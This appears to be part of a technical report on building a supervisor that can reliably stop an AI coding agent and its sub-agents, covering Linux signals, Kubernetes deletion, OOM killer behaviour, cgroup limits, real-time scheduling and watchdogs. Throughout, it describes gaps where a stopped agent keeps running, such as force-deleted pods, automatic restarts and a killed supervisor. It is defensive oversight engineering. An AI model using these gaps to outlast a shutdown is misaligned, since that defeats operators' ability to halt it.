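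Kubernetes groups containers into pods. A request to delete a pod goes to the API server, which keeps the cluster's records, and a program on the pod's machine, the kubelet, carries it out. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the kubelet first runs the pod's "preStop hook", a cleanup step inside the container, if there is one. It then has SIGTERM sent to each container's main process. The two steps share a 30-second limit, though a hook still running at the end gets 2 more seconds. After that, any remaining processes are sent SIGKILL.

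If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the full grace period begins again. A restart after 25 seconds would delay SIGKILL until at least 55 seconds after the request, and the kubelet may restart more than once on a machine that is short of memory.

Force-deleting a pod may not stop the agent running in it. The API server removes the pod's record immediately, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the pod's processes have ended. Kubernetes warns that they may continue to run "on the cluster indefinitely". If the machine is unreachable, the deletion may not reach the kubelet. The engineer's list of pods would then show no agent while the harness kept calling its model.

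A forced deletion can leave two agents running. Some pods have a fixed name that only one pod may use at a time. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* explains that the deletion frees the name whether or not the old processes are dead, so the cluster can start a replacement while they are still running. Two copies of the coding agent could then edit the same repository. Operators can confirm that the first copy has ended only by checking the machine itself or establishing that it is off.

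Replacements can also appear after an ordinary stop. If the pod belongs to a group that Kubernetes keeps at a fixed size, the cluster starts a new pod as soon as the old one begins to shut down, so the engineer has to set the group's size to zero instead. On a single machine, systemd may treat a kill through cgroup.kill as a crash. If the service is set to restart after a failure, systemd restarts the harness after 100 milliseconds by default. The supervisor has to disable such restarts before it kills anything.

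### The total delay for the coding agent

In the running example, detection takes up to 5 seconds and the engineer takes up to 20 seconds to decide. Suppose delivery takes 1 second, the harness ignores SIGTERM, and the processes take 1 second to die after SIGKILL. The table below shows how long the agent can then keep acting, at 2 actions a second. It leaves out the controller's power cut.

| How the agent is stopped | Deliver and carry out | Total | Actions |
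|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor waits 8 s, then uses cgroup.kill | 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 s | 35 s | 70 |
| Docker's default | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 s | 37 s | 74 |
| Supervisor waits 8 s, then runs "docker stop" | 1 + 8 + 10 + 1 = 20 s | 45 s | 90 |
| Kubernetes' default, with a slow preStop hook | 1 + 30 + 2 + 1 = 34 s | 59 s | 118 |
| systemd's default | 1 + 90 + 1 = 92 s | 117 s | 234 |
| systemd's default, with a stop command that hangs | 1 + 90 + 90 + 1 = 182 s | 207 s | 414 |

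Only the first two fit within the 15 seconds that the controller allows for delivering and carrying out the stop. In the third, two grace periods run one after the other, and the controller cuts the power while Docker is still waiting. The supervisor has already given the harness 8 seconds, so its next step should be an immediate kill.

The 45-second requirement also applies to the sub-agents, which run on other machines. A sub-agent in a Kubernetes pod with default settings can act for up to 59 seconds. Reducing the pod's grace period to 8 seconds lowers that maximum to 37 seconds, as long as the kubelet doesn't restart.

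These figures assume that the processes die within a second of SIGKILL. If one is in an unkillable wait on a failed file server, the totals have no upper limit unless a controller cuts the power. The coding agent's own machine has such a controller, which keeps the worst case at 45 seconds. A sub-agent's machine needs a similar one to get the same limit.

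## Keeping the stop working when memory runs out

The totals for the coding agent assume that its processes die within a second of SIGKILL. On a machine with no free memory they can take much longer, because a process may need a little more memory before it can exit and release what it holds. The Linux kernel has ways to resolve this, but its developers designed them to keep the machine running, and they may kill the supervisor to do so.

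### What Linux does as memory runs short

Linux grants programs more memory than the machine has, which is called overcommit. This usually works because most programs request more than they use. In December 2015 Tetsuo Handa posted a test program to the kernel's mailing list that shows what happens when a program uses the memory it requested. The program doubled its request until the kernel refused, waited five seconds and began writing to the memory it had obtained. The kernel had granted about 2.2 GB, but memory ran out when the program had written to about 1.5 GB.

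An administrator can make the kernel refuse memory requests that would exceed a set limit by setting vm.overcommit_memory to 2. The agent's programs then get an error they can handle, but the supervisor may get the same error. Programs that reserve much more memory than they use may also fail to start.

A memory shortage is hard to see coming because Linux fills spare memory with cached copies of files. According to *Can you handle the pressure?* (2005), a paper on Linux memory management, the kernel tries to keep only a small number of pages free (a page is a block of memory, usually 4 KB), so a low "free" figure is normal. A rule such as "stop when less than 500 MB is free" should therefore use MemAvailable in /proc/meminfo, which estimates how much memory programs could still obtain, including cache the kernel can discard.

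When free memory falls below a set mark, a kernel thread starts reclaiming pages in the background. It discards file data that it can read again later and moves other data to swap space on the disk, if the machine has any. The kernel keeps a small reserve, min_free_kbytes. Michal Hocko, a kernel memory developer, says this reserve gives the thread room to work. If programs use memory faster than the thread recovers it, each program that requests more must reclaim pages itself before continuing, which slows everything down. The OOM killer acts only when reclaim fails.

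### Why a machine can stall for minutes without a kill

The kernel can keep successfully reclaiming memory long after the machine has become unusable. *Let's talk about the elephant in the room* (Tashkinov, 2019) told the kernel's developers how to reproduce this by starting a machine with 4 GB of memory and no swap, then opening browser tabs until one needs more memory than is available. The mouse pointer barely moved, the disk light flashed constantly, and Tashkinov couldn't start or close a program. The stall could last for minutes or longer.

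This is thrashing. A program's own instructions are also file data, so the kernel can discard them and must read them back from disk when the program needs them again. Johannes Weiner explained in the same discussion why the OOM killer may never run. The OOM killer starts when every page the kernel examines is temporarily locked because the disk is still reading or writing it. On a desktop or server with a fast disk, some pages finish loading while the kernel is still examining the others. The kernel discards the loaded pages again and counts that as progress.

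In 2019, Weiner wrote that the OOM killer might not act for at least 20 to 25 minutes while the system was entirely unresponsive. In 20 minutes, each of the coding agent's sub-agents could take 2,400 actions on its own machine. Reclaim has changed since then, so the delay may be different on a current kernel, but the report still rules out a design in which the supervisor leaves the decision to the OOM killer.

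### How the OOM killer chooses a victim

When the OOM killer does act, it gives each process a score and kills the one with the highest. The formula in the Linux kernel's source code, as of April 2026, amounts to this:

score = memory in use + swap in use + page tables + (oom_score_adj × total memory ÷ 1000)

The administrator can set oom_score_adj for each process to anything from −1000 to 1000. On the 16 GB machine without swap, each point changes the process's score by 16 MB. At the default setting of 0, the test run scores 12 GB and a supervisor using 60 MB scores 60 MB. A setting of −1000 exempts a process from the kernel's out-of-memory killer. The kernel also exempts its own threads and the first process on the machine.

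Another setting, oom_kill_allocating_task, makes the kernel skip this comparison and kill whichever process triggered the OOM killer. That could easily be the supervisor, which allocates memory whenever it takes a reading. Exempting the supervisor prevents this too.

The memory figures can be wrong. In early 2026, the kernel developers changed how the OOM killer counts memory, after one company's backup watchdog had acted on wrong readings. The watchdog was monitoring a five-thread service that normally used about 100 MB on a machine with 250 processors. The readings were off by tens of megabytes, and the error could in principle reach a gigabyte. The error grows with the number of processors, so it should be small on the eight-core machine. Exact counting takes longer. With 10,000 processes on 256 logical processors, the OOM killer now runs for 80 milliseconds instead of 3.

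### When the victim can't exit

Each process has a lock on its address space, the record of which memory it may use. A thread takes this lock to add or release memory, and a dying process needs it too. Rientjes's *oom*, the message that accompanied an early fix, describes how this could hang a machine. One thread held the lock while waiting for memory. The OOM killer then chose another thread that used the same memory, and that thread couldn't exit until it got the lock. The victim could draw on the kernel's emergency reserve, but the thread holding the lock could not. The kernel waited for each victim to exit before killing another, so neither thread could proceed.

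The repair lets a killed thread use the reserve when it requests memory, so it also helps a test run that the supervisor has killed. It does not help when the thread holding the lock belongs to a process that has not been killed.

Other locks can cause a similar standstill, even when the kernel has already killed the process that holds the lock, as Handa's 2015 test showed. While the main program filled memory, ten small processes appended data to a single file. The kernel killed two of the small ones, which freed almost nothing. The second couldn't exit because the first held a lock on which it was waiting, and the first was waiting for memory. More than 70 seconds later the second process was still stuck, and the machine's logging service was still waiting for memory. A supervisor that waits for the logging service to accept an entry before killing the agent would have been stuck as well.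 (The kernel then sometimes killed a child of the process it had chosen. It now kills the chosen process itself.)

In 2016 Hocko added the OOM reaper, a kernel thread that frees a killed program's memory without waiting for the program to exit. This is safe because the program will never use that memory again. According to the Linux kernel's *mm, oom*, the commit that introduced the reaper, the job needed its own thread because the kernel's shared worker threads might all be busy, possibly requesting memory themselves, and the background reclaim thread might be waiting for a lock. The reaper still needs the lock on the program's address space. It tries to take the lock, sleeps briefly if it can't, and gives up after ten attempts. Hocko called the solution "not 100%" because another thread might hold the lock throughout.

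The supervisor's spare thread should likewise exist before the emergency.

Giving up would still leave the OOM killer waiting for a victim that nobody could clear. In 2016, a further change by Hocko flagged such a victim so that the OOM killer would skip it and could choose another.

The current code works this way, with one delay added. After killing a victim, the kernel gives it two seconds to exit by itself, because the reaper might otherwise free memory that the victim needs for an orderly exit. The reaper then makes its ten attempts, a tenth of a second apart, and sets the flag. A stuck victim therefore delays the kernel by about three seconds. In the 7 seconds between the supervisor's cleanup deadline and the power cut, the kernel could give up on two victims and still be waiting for a third.

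The supervisor doesn't have to wait for the reaper. It can free the memory of a process that is already dying by calling process_mrelease, which Torvalds listed among recent additions in the notes for Linux 5.16. The supervisor identifies the process by a pidfd, a handle that can't end up pointing to a different process. The call runs on the supervisor's processor time, so it doesn't depend on the dying process getting to run. It can even recover most of the memory of a process stuck in an unkillable wait on a file server. But the call waits for the address-space lock, so the supervisor should make it from a spare thread. It also fails if another live process shares the memory.

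### The test harness that died with its test

The flag that keeps the OOM killer moving can also make it kill more processes than it needs to. In 2018 Rientjes, who works on the kernel at Google, described this happening to harnesses for testing the kernel, in a passage that Handa quoted in his reply. A harness started a test, and the test started a memory hog, a program meant to use up the memory and die. Often the OOM killer killed the test and the harness too. Some hogs had locked their memory so that the kernel couldn't swap it out, and the reaper couldn't free locked memory at the time. Others had so many threads competing for the address-space lock that the reaper couldn't get it. In either case, the reaper set the flag, and the OOM killer moved on to the next process while the hog was still exiting.

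Rientjes (2018) gave a small, reproducible example. In a control group limited to 128 MB, one process locked 120 MB of memory and two others locked 60 MB each. The kernel killed the large process and, 43 milliseconds later, one of the small ones, although the first kill would have freed enough memory.

Rientjes proposed that the kernel wait ten seconds after choosing a victim before choosing another. He wrote that fewer than 0.04 percent of cases at Google were true standstills, and that the kernel was killing extra processes in the rest to resolve those few quickly. Hocko rejected the patch, saying that a timeout would only hide the problem and that he had seen no reports from real workloads. He wanted the reaper to handle locked memory instead. Handa noted that by July the patches were about to leave the kernel's development tree.

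The current code largely does what Hocko wanted. The reaper no longer skips private memory just because a program has locked it. The two-second delay gives victims some of the time Rientjes wanted, so his example should now be less of a problem. But the flag remains, and Handa's objection to relying on the lock still applies. A thread may hold the lock while stuck in some other unkillable wait, and then the OOM killer moves on to the next process.

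On the coding agent's machine, the out-of-memory killer could kill the supervisor next. The supervisor has a low score because it uses little memory, but that only means processes with higher scores are killed first. If the supervisor is killed, the harness may keep running unsupervised.

### Protecting the supervisor and limiting the agent

An engineer can make the supervisor less likely to be killed when memory runs out, and can also keep the agent from using up the machine's memory. With only the first measure, the supervisor survives but may still have to wait for memory. These settings do both on the 16 GB machine.

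| Setting | Value | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| memory.high, agent's group | 8 GB | Slows the group down above this amount | Also slows the harness's cleanup |
| memory.max, agent's group | 10 GB | Starts the OOM killer inside the group if reclaim can't keep it below this amount | The agent can't use the rest of the machine |
| memory.swap.max, agent's group | 0 | Keeps the group from spilling into swap | Large tasks fail sooner |
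| memory.oom.group, agent's group | 1 | Kills everything in the group together | One oversized test run ends the whole agent |
| memory.min, supervisor's group | 128 MB | Keeps the kernel from reclaiming that much of the supervisor's memory | Other programs can't have it |
| oom_score_adj, supervisor | −1000 | Exempts the supervisor from the OOM killer | If the supervisor leaks memory, the kernel can't kill it |
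| mlockall, called by the supervisor | 64 MB obtained at start-up | Keeps the supervisor's code and data in memory | The memory is gone for good, used or not |

The most effective protection is a memory limit, memory.max, on the agent's group. When a group reaches this limit and triggers the OOM killer, only processes in that group are killed, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*. The OOM killer then cannot kill the supervisor or the engineer's login session, which are outside the group. Where an outside program monitors the group, the documentation recommends memory.high, which slows the group and gives that program time to act. A group can still exceed memory.max temporarily and memory.high under extreme conditions.

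Killing the whole group prevents the OOM killer from ending the test run while the harness carries on. To keep the harness running, an engineer can put each test run in a subgroup with its own limit and set memory.oom.group only there. The agent then survives an oversized test, but the supervisor has to stop it separately. For the coding agent, killing the whole group is reasonable because the 10 GB limit is about two and a half times the highest peak memory use in *AgentCgroup*, so an agent that reaches it has almost certainly gone wrong. The write-ahead record protects the agent's work. Automatic restart of the container has to be off.

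A process in the agent's group with an oom_score_adj of −1000 survives even a group kill. A process can get this value by accident, since new processes inherit it from their parent. If the supervisor starts the container itself, it has to reset the value to 0 for the child. Lowering the value takes a special privilege, which the agent shouldn't have.

memory.min is easy to misread as a reservation. It protects memory the supervisor already holds and sets nothing aside for later requests, so the supervisor has to obtain its memory at start-up and write to all of it. The groups above it cap the protection, so the engineer must set the value on each of them too, down to the supervisor's own group. (The memory_recursiveprot option, described in the Linux kernel documentation, passes protection down automatically.) There is also a gap for shared libraries. The kernel charges each page to whichever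 group first loaded it, so part of the supervisor's code may count towards another group and lack protection. Locking the memory with mlockall closes this gap.

A supervisor may also want to lower the agent's memory limit during a shortage. By default, the program that writes the new limit has to reclaim the memory itself, which could tie up the supervisor. Opening the limit file in non-blocking mode leaves that work to the agent's processes, but according to the documentation, memory use may then take indefinitely long to fall. For an urgent stop, cgroup.kill is better.

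### Killing on pressure instead of amount

Limits on the agent's group don't help when another program causes the shortage. A pressure-based killer partly covers that case. It reads the kernel's pressure figures, which give the share of time programs spend waiting for memory, so it can detect thrashing that the kernel wrongly treats as progress. Android uses one, and Facebook did too, according to a developer of Android's killer in the 2019 discussion.

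The user-space out-of-memory killer most Linux engineers will encounter is systemd-oomd, which kills all the processes in a group under memory pressure. By default, it acts when pressure has stayed above 60 percent for 30 seconds, according to systemd's manual. The administrator can reduce the wait to one second, but memory use growing at 3 GB/s would still consume another 3 GB in that time.

According to systemd's documentation, systemd-oomd can kill only the groups below a service with the "kill" setting, not the service itself. Those groups must have no subgroups or must have memory.oom.group set to 1. An engineer who puts the setting directly on the agent's service may therefore get no protection. The documentation also strongly recommends swap, because a machine without it locks up much faster and systemd-oomd may not respond in time.

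This conflicts a little with setting memory.swap.max = 0 for the agent's group, but the machine can still have swap for its other programs. That swap gives systemd-oomd more time to act when something other than the agent causes the shortage, and the agent is still held to its limit.

Daniel Drake reported in 2019 that a simple killer of this kind had ended his team's memory hangs, with machines recovering in under 30 seconds and usually in 10 to 15. A participant named ndrw replied that a lock-up of that length was hardly an excellent result, and that such killers were poor at detecting an imminent freeze. A delay of 10 to 15 seconds would use most or all of the time the controller allows for delivering and carrying out the coding agent's stop. A pressure-based killer is worth having as a backup, but the stop shouldn't depend on it.

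### The burst on a 16 GB machine

To find the agent's limit, the engineer starts from what everything else needs:

agent's limit = total memory − highest use by everything else − margin

Suppose the operating system, its services, the supervisor and the engineer's session use at most 3.5 GB of a 16 GB machine. A margin of 2.5 GB leaves room for a new login, for a group that briefly exceeds its limit, and for kernel memory that isn't counted towards any group. The agent's limit is then 16 − 3.5 − 2.5 = 10 GB. If two agents share the machine, their limits must add up to no more than 10 GB.

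The margin is a judgement. An engineer should check it by filling the agent's group to its limit and then logging in.

Suppose the harness is using 0.2 GB of memory and everything else is using 3.5 GB. The faulty test run then starts loading data at 3 GB/s, the planning figure taken from *AgentCgroup*, and continues for longer than the bursts recorded in that paper.

| Time | Without limits | With the limits |
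|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12.3 GB is available | 12.3 GB is available |
| 2.6 s | 4.5 GB is left, and nothing has reacted | The group reaches 8 GB, and the kernel begins to slow it and alerts the supervisor |
| 3.3 s | 2.5 GB is left | If slowing had no effect, the group reaches 10 GB, and the kernel kills the harness and the test run |
| 4.1 s | Memory runs out, and programs have to reclaim pages themselves | The killed processes are exiting, with 2.5 GB still available to everything else |
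| 4.3 s | The OOM killer may act, or the machine may start to thrash | The processes have gone, and 12.5 GB is available |
| 5 s | The supervisor's next reading is due but may never come | The supervisor confirms that the group is empty |
| Up to 45 s | If the machine is still thrashing, the controller cuts the power | The agent stays off until the engineer permits a restart |

The alert at 2.6 seconds comes from memory.events, a file in the group's directory. The kernel reports a change to it when the group passes one of its limits, so a supervisor that opened the file at start-up doesn't have to wait for its next timed reading.

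Without the limits, the better case is that the OOM killer kills the test run soon after 4.1 seconds. The harness then records a failed test and continues, as it did when the engineer's stop command failed. In the worse case, the machine thrashes and the supervisor can't pass on orders, so the sub-agents keep working until their own controllers stop them. At 2 actions a second each, they can take 180 actions in 45 seconds. With the limits, the supervisor can treat the alert at 8 GB as a stop order. If delivering the order takes 1 second, the sub-agents' cleanup takes 8 and the kill takes 1, the sub-agents stop after 12.6 seconds and about 50 actions.

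The limits also help if the test run gets stuck while exiting. It may keep its 10 GB for minutes, but the supervisor still has memory to write to cgroup.kill, call process_mrelease and report the fault. These timings are calculations, and the evidence for the settings comes from kernel developers' tests and from ordinary servers and desktops, not from stopping AI agents.

### Memory that the limits miss

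The group's limit covers most of the memory the kernel uses on the agent's behalf, including page tables, thread stacks and network buffers. Some kernel memory isn't counted towards any group, particularly memory that device drivers allocate. An agent that makes a driver allocate a lot can use up the machine's memory while its group is well below 10 GB. Huge pages, large blocks of memory that some databases and numerical programs use, count towards the limit only if the administrator has turned on an option.

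Memory can also stay in use after the processes that filled it have exited. On Linux, /dev/shm is a directory whose files exist only in memory. If the test run loads its data there, killing the run doesn't delete the files, so the group stays near its memory limit. The supervisor should give the container a small /dev/shm of its own and remove it after the stop.

The reaper and process_mrelease both skip huge pages, shared memory and memory that belongs to a device, so a process that holds most of its memory in these forms frees little until it exits. The kernel can reap private locked memory after it kills a process but can't reclaim it before then, so an agent that locks several gigabytes brings on a shortage sooner. Linux limits how much memory an ordinary account may lock, and the agent's account should keep a low limit.

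The memory.max limit doesn't cover a graphics card's own memory, and running out of that memory doesn't block a supervisor that never uses the card. But the driver may also hold ordinary memory for the agent, and may not release it while the card isn't responding.

A supervisor that has locked all its memory still relies on the kernel, which may need to allocate memory to open a file, send a message or start a thread. Opening files and connections in advance avoids many of these allocations, but writing to an open connection still needs a buffer. If that allocation stalls, or a stuck thread holds a kernel lock the supervisor needs, no setting on the machine can guarantee that the supervisor will stop the agent.

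## Keeping the stop working when the processor is saturated

A supervisor that has locked all its memory still cannot run until the kernel schedules it on a processor core. A single coding agent rarely saturates the processor, but several on one machine can, as can a faulty tool call that keeps starting threads.

### How long an ordinary thread waits

A supervisor at ordinary priority takes turns with every other thread that is ready to run on its core, so it waits longer as their number grows. If a stop needs 10 ms of processor time and the agent's threads are spread evenly over the eight cores, 500 threads (the limit suggested earlier for the container) put about 63 on each core, and the stop takes about 0.6 seconds. With 20,000 threads it takes about 25 seconds, and the controller will have cut the power by then.

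Control groups improve these figures. When processor control is on, the kernel divides time first among groups and then among the threads in each group, so 20,000 threads in one container count as one competitor. Groups receive time in proportion to their cpu.weight setting, which is 100 by default. If the supervisor's group has a weight of 1,000 and the agent's has 100, the supervisor can get 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 91 percent, of a core that both need. Weights apply only between groups with the same parent, so a high weight on a group deep inside another may have little effect.

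The cpu.max quota caps the agent's total processor time. Setting it to 600 ms in every 100 ms gives the agent six cores' worth. Its threads can still occupy all eight cores at once, using up the quota in 75 ms, and the whole group then pauses for the remaining 25 ms. To keep one core free all the time, the engineer can use cpuset.cpus to confine the agent to the other seven. This takes away an eighth of the machine's processing capacity, which a single coding agent will seldom need. The kernel may still do some of the agent's disk and network work on the free core.

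A quota can also delay the agent's exit. Killed threads need processor time to exit, and a group that has used up its quota gets none until the next period. After writing to cgroup.kill, the supervisor can safely remove the quota, because the killed threads won't run any more of their own code.

### Real-time priority and its safeguard

The supervisor can avoid most of this competition by running its short stop routine at real-time priority. Under Linux's SCHED_FIFO policy, a real-time thread runs before every ordinary thread and keeps the core until it has to wait, yields or is displaced by a real-time thread of higher priority. Only the stop routine should have this priority. The code that reads figures and writes logs can stay at ordinary priority, where a fault does less damage.

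The agent must not have permission to raise its own priority, because cpu.max doesn't restrict real-time threads. New processes also inherit their parent's scheduling policy by default, so a real-time supervisor that starts the container has to set the "reset on fork" flag, or the agent will run at real-time priority too.

A real-time thread stuck in a loop could keep ordinary programs off its core forever, including the engineer's login session. Linux's older safeguard, real-time throttling, limited real-time threads to 950 ms in each second. *DL Server* (Bristot de Oliveira, 2023) lists problems with throttling, including that it could leave a processor idle and that many people turned it off. *sched/deadline: Introduce deadline servers* (Zijlstra) explains that throttling also held real-time threads back when no ordinary thread needed the time.

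Phoronix's *Linux 6.12 Scheduler Code Adds SCHED_DEADLINE Servers & Complete EEVDF* reported the replacement, called a deadline server, in September 2024. A deadline server instead reserves processor time that the kernel uses to run ordinary threads when real-time threads have shut them out. A memory dump in the kernel patch *sched/deadline: Fix RT task potential starvation when expiry time passed* shows an allowance of 50 ms in each second. The first version could run an ordinary thread ahead of a real-time one even on an idle machine, so Bristot de Oliveira, in *sched/deadline: Deferrable dl server*, made the server wait before running ordinary threads.

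A stop routine that runs for 2 ms will hardly ever trigger this safeguard. But if another real-time thread has been using nearly all of the core's time, the stop may have to wait up to 50 ms while ordinary threads run.

Faults in the safeguard have caused much longer waits. On machines that combine fast and slow cores, the kernel adjusted the server's recorded running time for the speed of the core. *sched/deadline: Fix dl_server runtime calculation formula* gives an example in which 50 ms of running counted as about 0.24 ms, so the server could block real-time threads for over 10 seconds. The fixes for Linux 6.17-rc4 in August 2025 addressed a different fault, in which the kernel kept trying to requeue the server and starved a real-time task. In September 2025, Zijlstra posted a patch for the opposite failure, in which the server got stuck and ordinary threads got no processor time.

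These bugs have been fixed, and the new design is better than the old one. But a 10-second delay would use up most of the 15 seconds allowed for delivering and carrying out the stop, so an engineer should measure the delay on the kernel the machine will run.

### Calculating the worst case

Engineers of real-time systems, where a late answer counts as a failure, can calculate the longest time a task may take to respond. For tasks with fixed priorities on one core, the equation is:

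R = B + C + Σ ceil(R / Tj) · Cj

R is the response time, from the moment the stop routine is ready to run until it finishes. C is the processor time the routine needs. B is the longest time a lower-priority task can delay it, usually by holding a lock. The sum covers every higher-priority task j. Cj is the most processor time task j uses in one run, and Tj is the shortest interval between its starts. "Ceil" means rounding up to a whole number, so ceil(R / Tj) is the number of times task j can start during the response.

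R appears on both sides of the equation, so the calculation starts with a guess and repeats until the answer stops changing. For example, a stop routine needs 2 ms and never waits for a lower-priority task. Two tasks have higher priority than the routine. One runs for 4 ms every 10 ms, and the other runs for 6 ms every 20 ms.

| Trial value of R | Own time | First task | Second task | New value of R |
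|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 2 ms | 1 × 4 ms | 1 × 6 ms | 12 ms |
| 12 ms | 2 ms | 2 × 4 ms | 1 × 6 ms | 16 ms |
| 16 ms | 2 ms | 2 × 4 ms | 1 × 6 ms | 16 ms |

The stop finishes within 16 ms, eight times as long as the routine itself runs.

Now suppose the second task needs 12 ms instead of 6. The two tasks then need 2 × 4 + 12 = 20 ms in every 20 ms, which leaves no time for the stop. The trial values go 18, 22, 38, 42, 58 and keep growing, so the equation has no solution and nobody can guarantee when the stop will finish. A test under light load might still show it finishing quickly, because tasks often use less than their maximum time.

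If the stop routine has the highest priority, the sum disappears and R = B + 2 ms, whatever the other tasks do. This is the main reason to give it that priority. An agent's tool calls have no known Cj or Tj, so an engineer can't calculate an upper limit on R if the stop routine ranks below them.

On Linux, the equation gives an estimate rather than a guarantee, because work moves between cores, hardware interrupts take precedence over every thread, and some kernel code runs to completion before yielding the processor. The estimate has to include all of these delays and the deadline server's 50 ms.

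### The lock that reset Mars Pathfinder

At top priority, everything depends on B, which can be far longer than it looks. NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander had this problem in 1997, and *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) explains how it happened. Reeves led Pathfinder's software team and later Spirit's.

Pathfinder's one processor exchanged data with its instruments eight times a second. A high-priority task distributed the incoming data, and a low-priority task handled weather measurements. The two tasks passed data using a lock inside the commercial operating system. On Mars, the weather task took the lock, but several medium-priority tasks became ready and took over the processor before it could release the lock. When the distribution task needed the lock, it had to wait for the weather task, which was waiting for the medium-priority tasks. Engineers call this kind of delay, in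 which lower-priority tasks hold up a higher-priority one, priority inversion.

Another task, which scheduled the next exchange, checked every cycle that distribution had finished. When it found that distribution had not finished, the software reset the computer. The lander kept the data it had already collected, but it did not carry out the rest of that day's commanded activities until the next day. By Reeves's account, this check detected the failure, whereas *Mars Rover Experience with Threads*, a popular account, credits a watchdog timer.

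The team reproduced the fault in the laboratory in under 18 hours. They fixed it with priority inheritance, in which a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the highest-priority task waiting for that lock. The weather task could then run ahead of the medium-priority tasks and release the lock. Jones and Reeves (1997) trace the method to a 1990 paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky. The operating system already supported priority inheritance, but its supplier had left it off by default for speed. Turning it on changed every lock of that kind on the spacecraft, so the team analysed and tested the effects first.

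The team had seen the reset before landing but couldn't reproduce it. According to Reeves, the fault occurred only when weather data and heavily loaded medium-priority tasks coincided, and data rates on Mars were higher than the best case in the tests.

A supervisor can easily end up with this arrangement. Its stop thread runs at top priority, while its logging thread runs at ordinary priority and competes with the agent's threads. If the two supervisor threads share a lock and the logging thread needs another 5 ms of processor time before releasing it, the stop thread waits about 50 ms with ten threads on the core and about 5 seconds with a thousand. With priority inheritance, it waits 5 ms and the stop takes 7 ms.

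On Linux, a programmer has to request priority inheritance for each lock, and Python's ordinary locks don't support it. Priority inheritance also doesn't help when the thread holding the lock is waiting for memory or a disk, as Spirit's file-writing task was, because a higher priority doesn't make either available. The stop thread is safer if it shares no locks with anything slower.

### What a watchdog can detect

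These measures make the supervisor less likely to stall, but something still has to act if it does. A simple watchdog fires if the supervisor doesn't restart its timer within a set limit, say 10 seconds. This catches a program that has halted, but not one stuck in a loop that keeps restarting the timer. A windowed watchdog also fires if the timer is restarted too soon. With a window of 1 to 10 seconds, a program that restarts the timer every few milliseconds triggers it at once.

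A software watchdog is a timer in another program or in the kernel. It can single out one failed process and record details, but it needs the same processor and often the same memory as the program it watches. A hardware watchdog, which many servers have, is a separate circuit that can usually reset the machine even if the kernel has stopped. It detects only whether the signal that restarts its timer has arrived, so the software that sends the signal must first check that the system is working.

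On many Linux machines, systemd itself can restart the hardware timer. The signal is then evidence that systemd is running, but not that the supervisor could stop an agent.

### The dispute over Toyota's watchdog

The best-documented criticism of a misplaced restart signal comes from a lawsuit that Jean Bookout and the estate of Barbara Schwarz brought against Toyota over unintended acceleration. One hearing took place on 11 October 2013 (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' software expert, had spent about 18 months examining Toyota's engine software with a team. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, he argues that the watchdog could never detect the death of most of the software's tasks.

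The software restarted the watchdog from a routine triggered by the processor's regular clock tick. Such a routine can keep running after the tasks that control the engine have stopped. According to the slides, the watchdog also couldn't reliably detect an overloaded processor and let overloads of up to 1.5 seconds affect the car.

Barr used vehicle tests and analysis of the code to list what followed the death of each of the 24 tasks. The watchdog reset the computer in only one case. In 15 cases, nothing detected the failure in at least one vehicle test. In the other eight, another mechanism stalled the engine or cut its fuel, but in four of those it did so only if the driver changed the pressure on a pedal. One task calculated the throttle position and also contained all five of the software's fail-safe modes, so its death disabled the fail-safes too. In a test of that failure, a car with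 its cruise control set to 68 mph passed 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

Toyota said it had found no flaws in its electronic throttle control and that its earlier recalls had addressed the safety concerns, MPR News reported in February 2011 (*Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas*). In a related federal case, Toyota asked the court to strike Barr's report as an improper attempt to introduce a new theory of the defect (Bronstad, 2013, *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*).

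Toyota could also cite NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011), which covered more than 280,000 lines of code and tests on six cars whose owners had complained. NASA found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself, and did not consider the electronics a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers reported. It did find single faults that could open the throttle slightly, and one that could make it jump to 15 degrees when combined with the driver's input. It also described a hypothetical cause, a software malfunction that the monitoring system would miss, but found no path in the code that led to one.

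NASA cautioned in its report that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". The U.S. Department of Transportation was less careful when it released the results in February 2011. It quoted Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood as saying there was "no electronic-based cause" for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas.

Barr's evidence goes further than NASA's in some respects. NASA's software study lasted four months, and its report lists error-detecting memory among the car's protections. Barr states that the main processor's memory had no such protection, and that one region of memory was up to 94 percent full, whereas Toyota had told NASA 41 percent. But lawyers suing Toyota had hired him, as he acknowledges in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). He also concedes in his slides that he couldn't identify with certainty which defect was responsible in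 the Bookout case, and says only that an undetected task death was more likely than not.

For someone designing a watchdog, the results of killing each task in turn matter more than the cause of the crash. An engineer can run the same test on a supervisor in an afternoon.

### A restart signal that depends on the supervisor's work

The supervisor should restart the watchdog only if every part of the stop path it runs has recently done its job. For the coding agent, those parts are the threads that read the memory figures, receive stop orders, contact the sub-agents' supervisors and kill the container.

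```
each critical thread, after a complete pass:
    last_done[thread] = now

checking thread, once a second:
    if every thread finished a pass in the last 3 seconds:
        restart the hardware watchdog
    # otherwise do nothing, and the watchdog will fire
```

Each pass has to include real work. The thread that receives orders can process a harmless test order, and the killing thread can write to the cgroup.kill file of an empty control group. That write needs a kernel lock that a real kill would also need, so if the lock is stuck, the thread stalls and the signal stops.

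With a 10-second timer, the watchdog fires at most 3 + 10 = 13 seconds after a critical thread stalls. This is within the 45-second requirement, though the agent can take up to 26 actions on its own machine in those 13 seconds. The checking thread must also run at real-time priority, or a busy processor could delay the signal even when the supervisor is working properly.

### What a reset costs

A short timer limits the damage an unsupervised agent can do, but it also causes false resets. A cloud provider may pause a virtual machine for several seconds while moving it to other hardware, which may trigger a watchdog on a short timer even though the supervisor is healthy. If each of 1,000 machines has one false reset in 1,000 days, the operator sees an average of one a day, and each can destroy minutes of an agent's work. Operators who see enough false resets may turn the watchdog off, as many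 did with real-time throttling.

A supervisor that is running but too slow is a different case. If it would take 25 seconds to act on a stop order, it can't meet the requirement, so a reset is correct.

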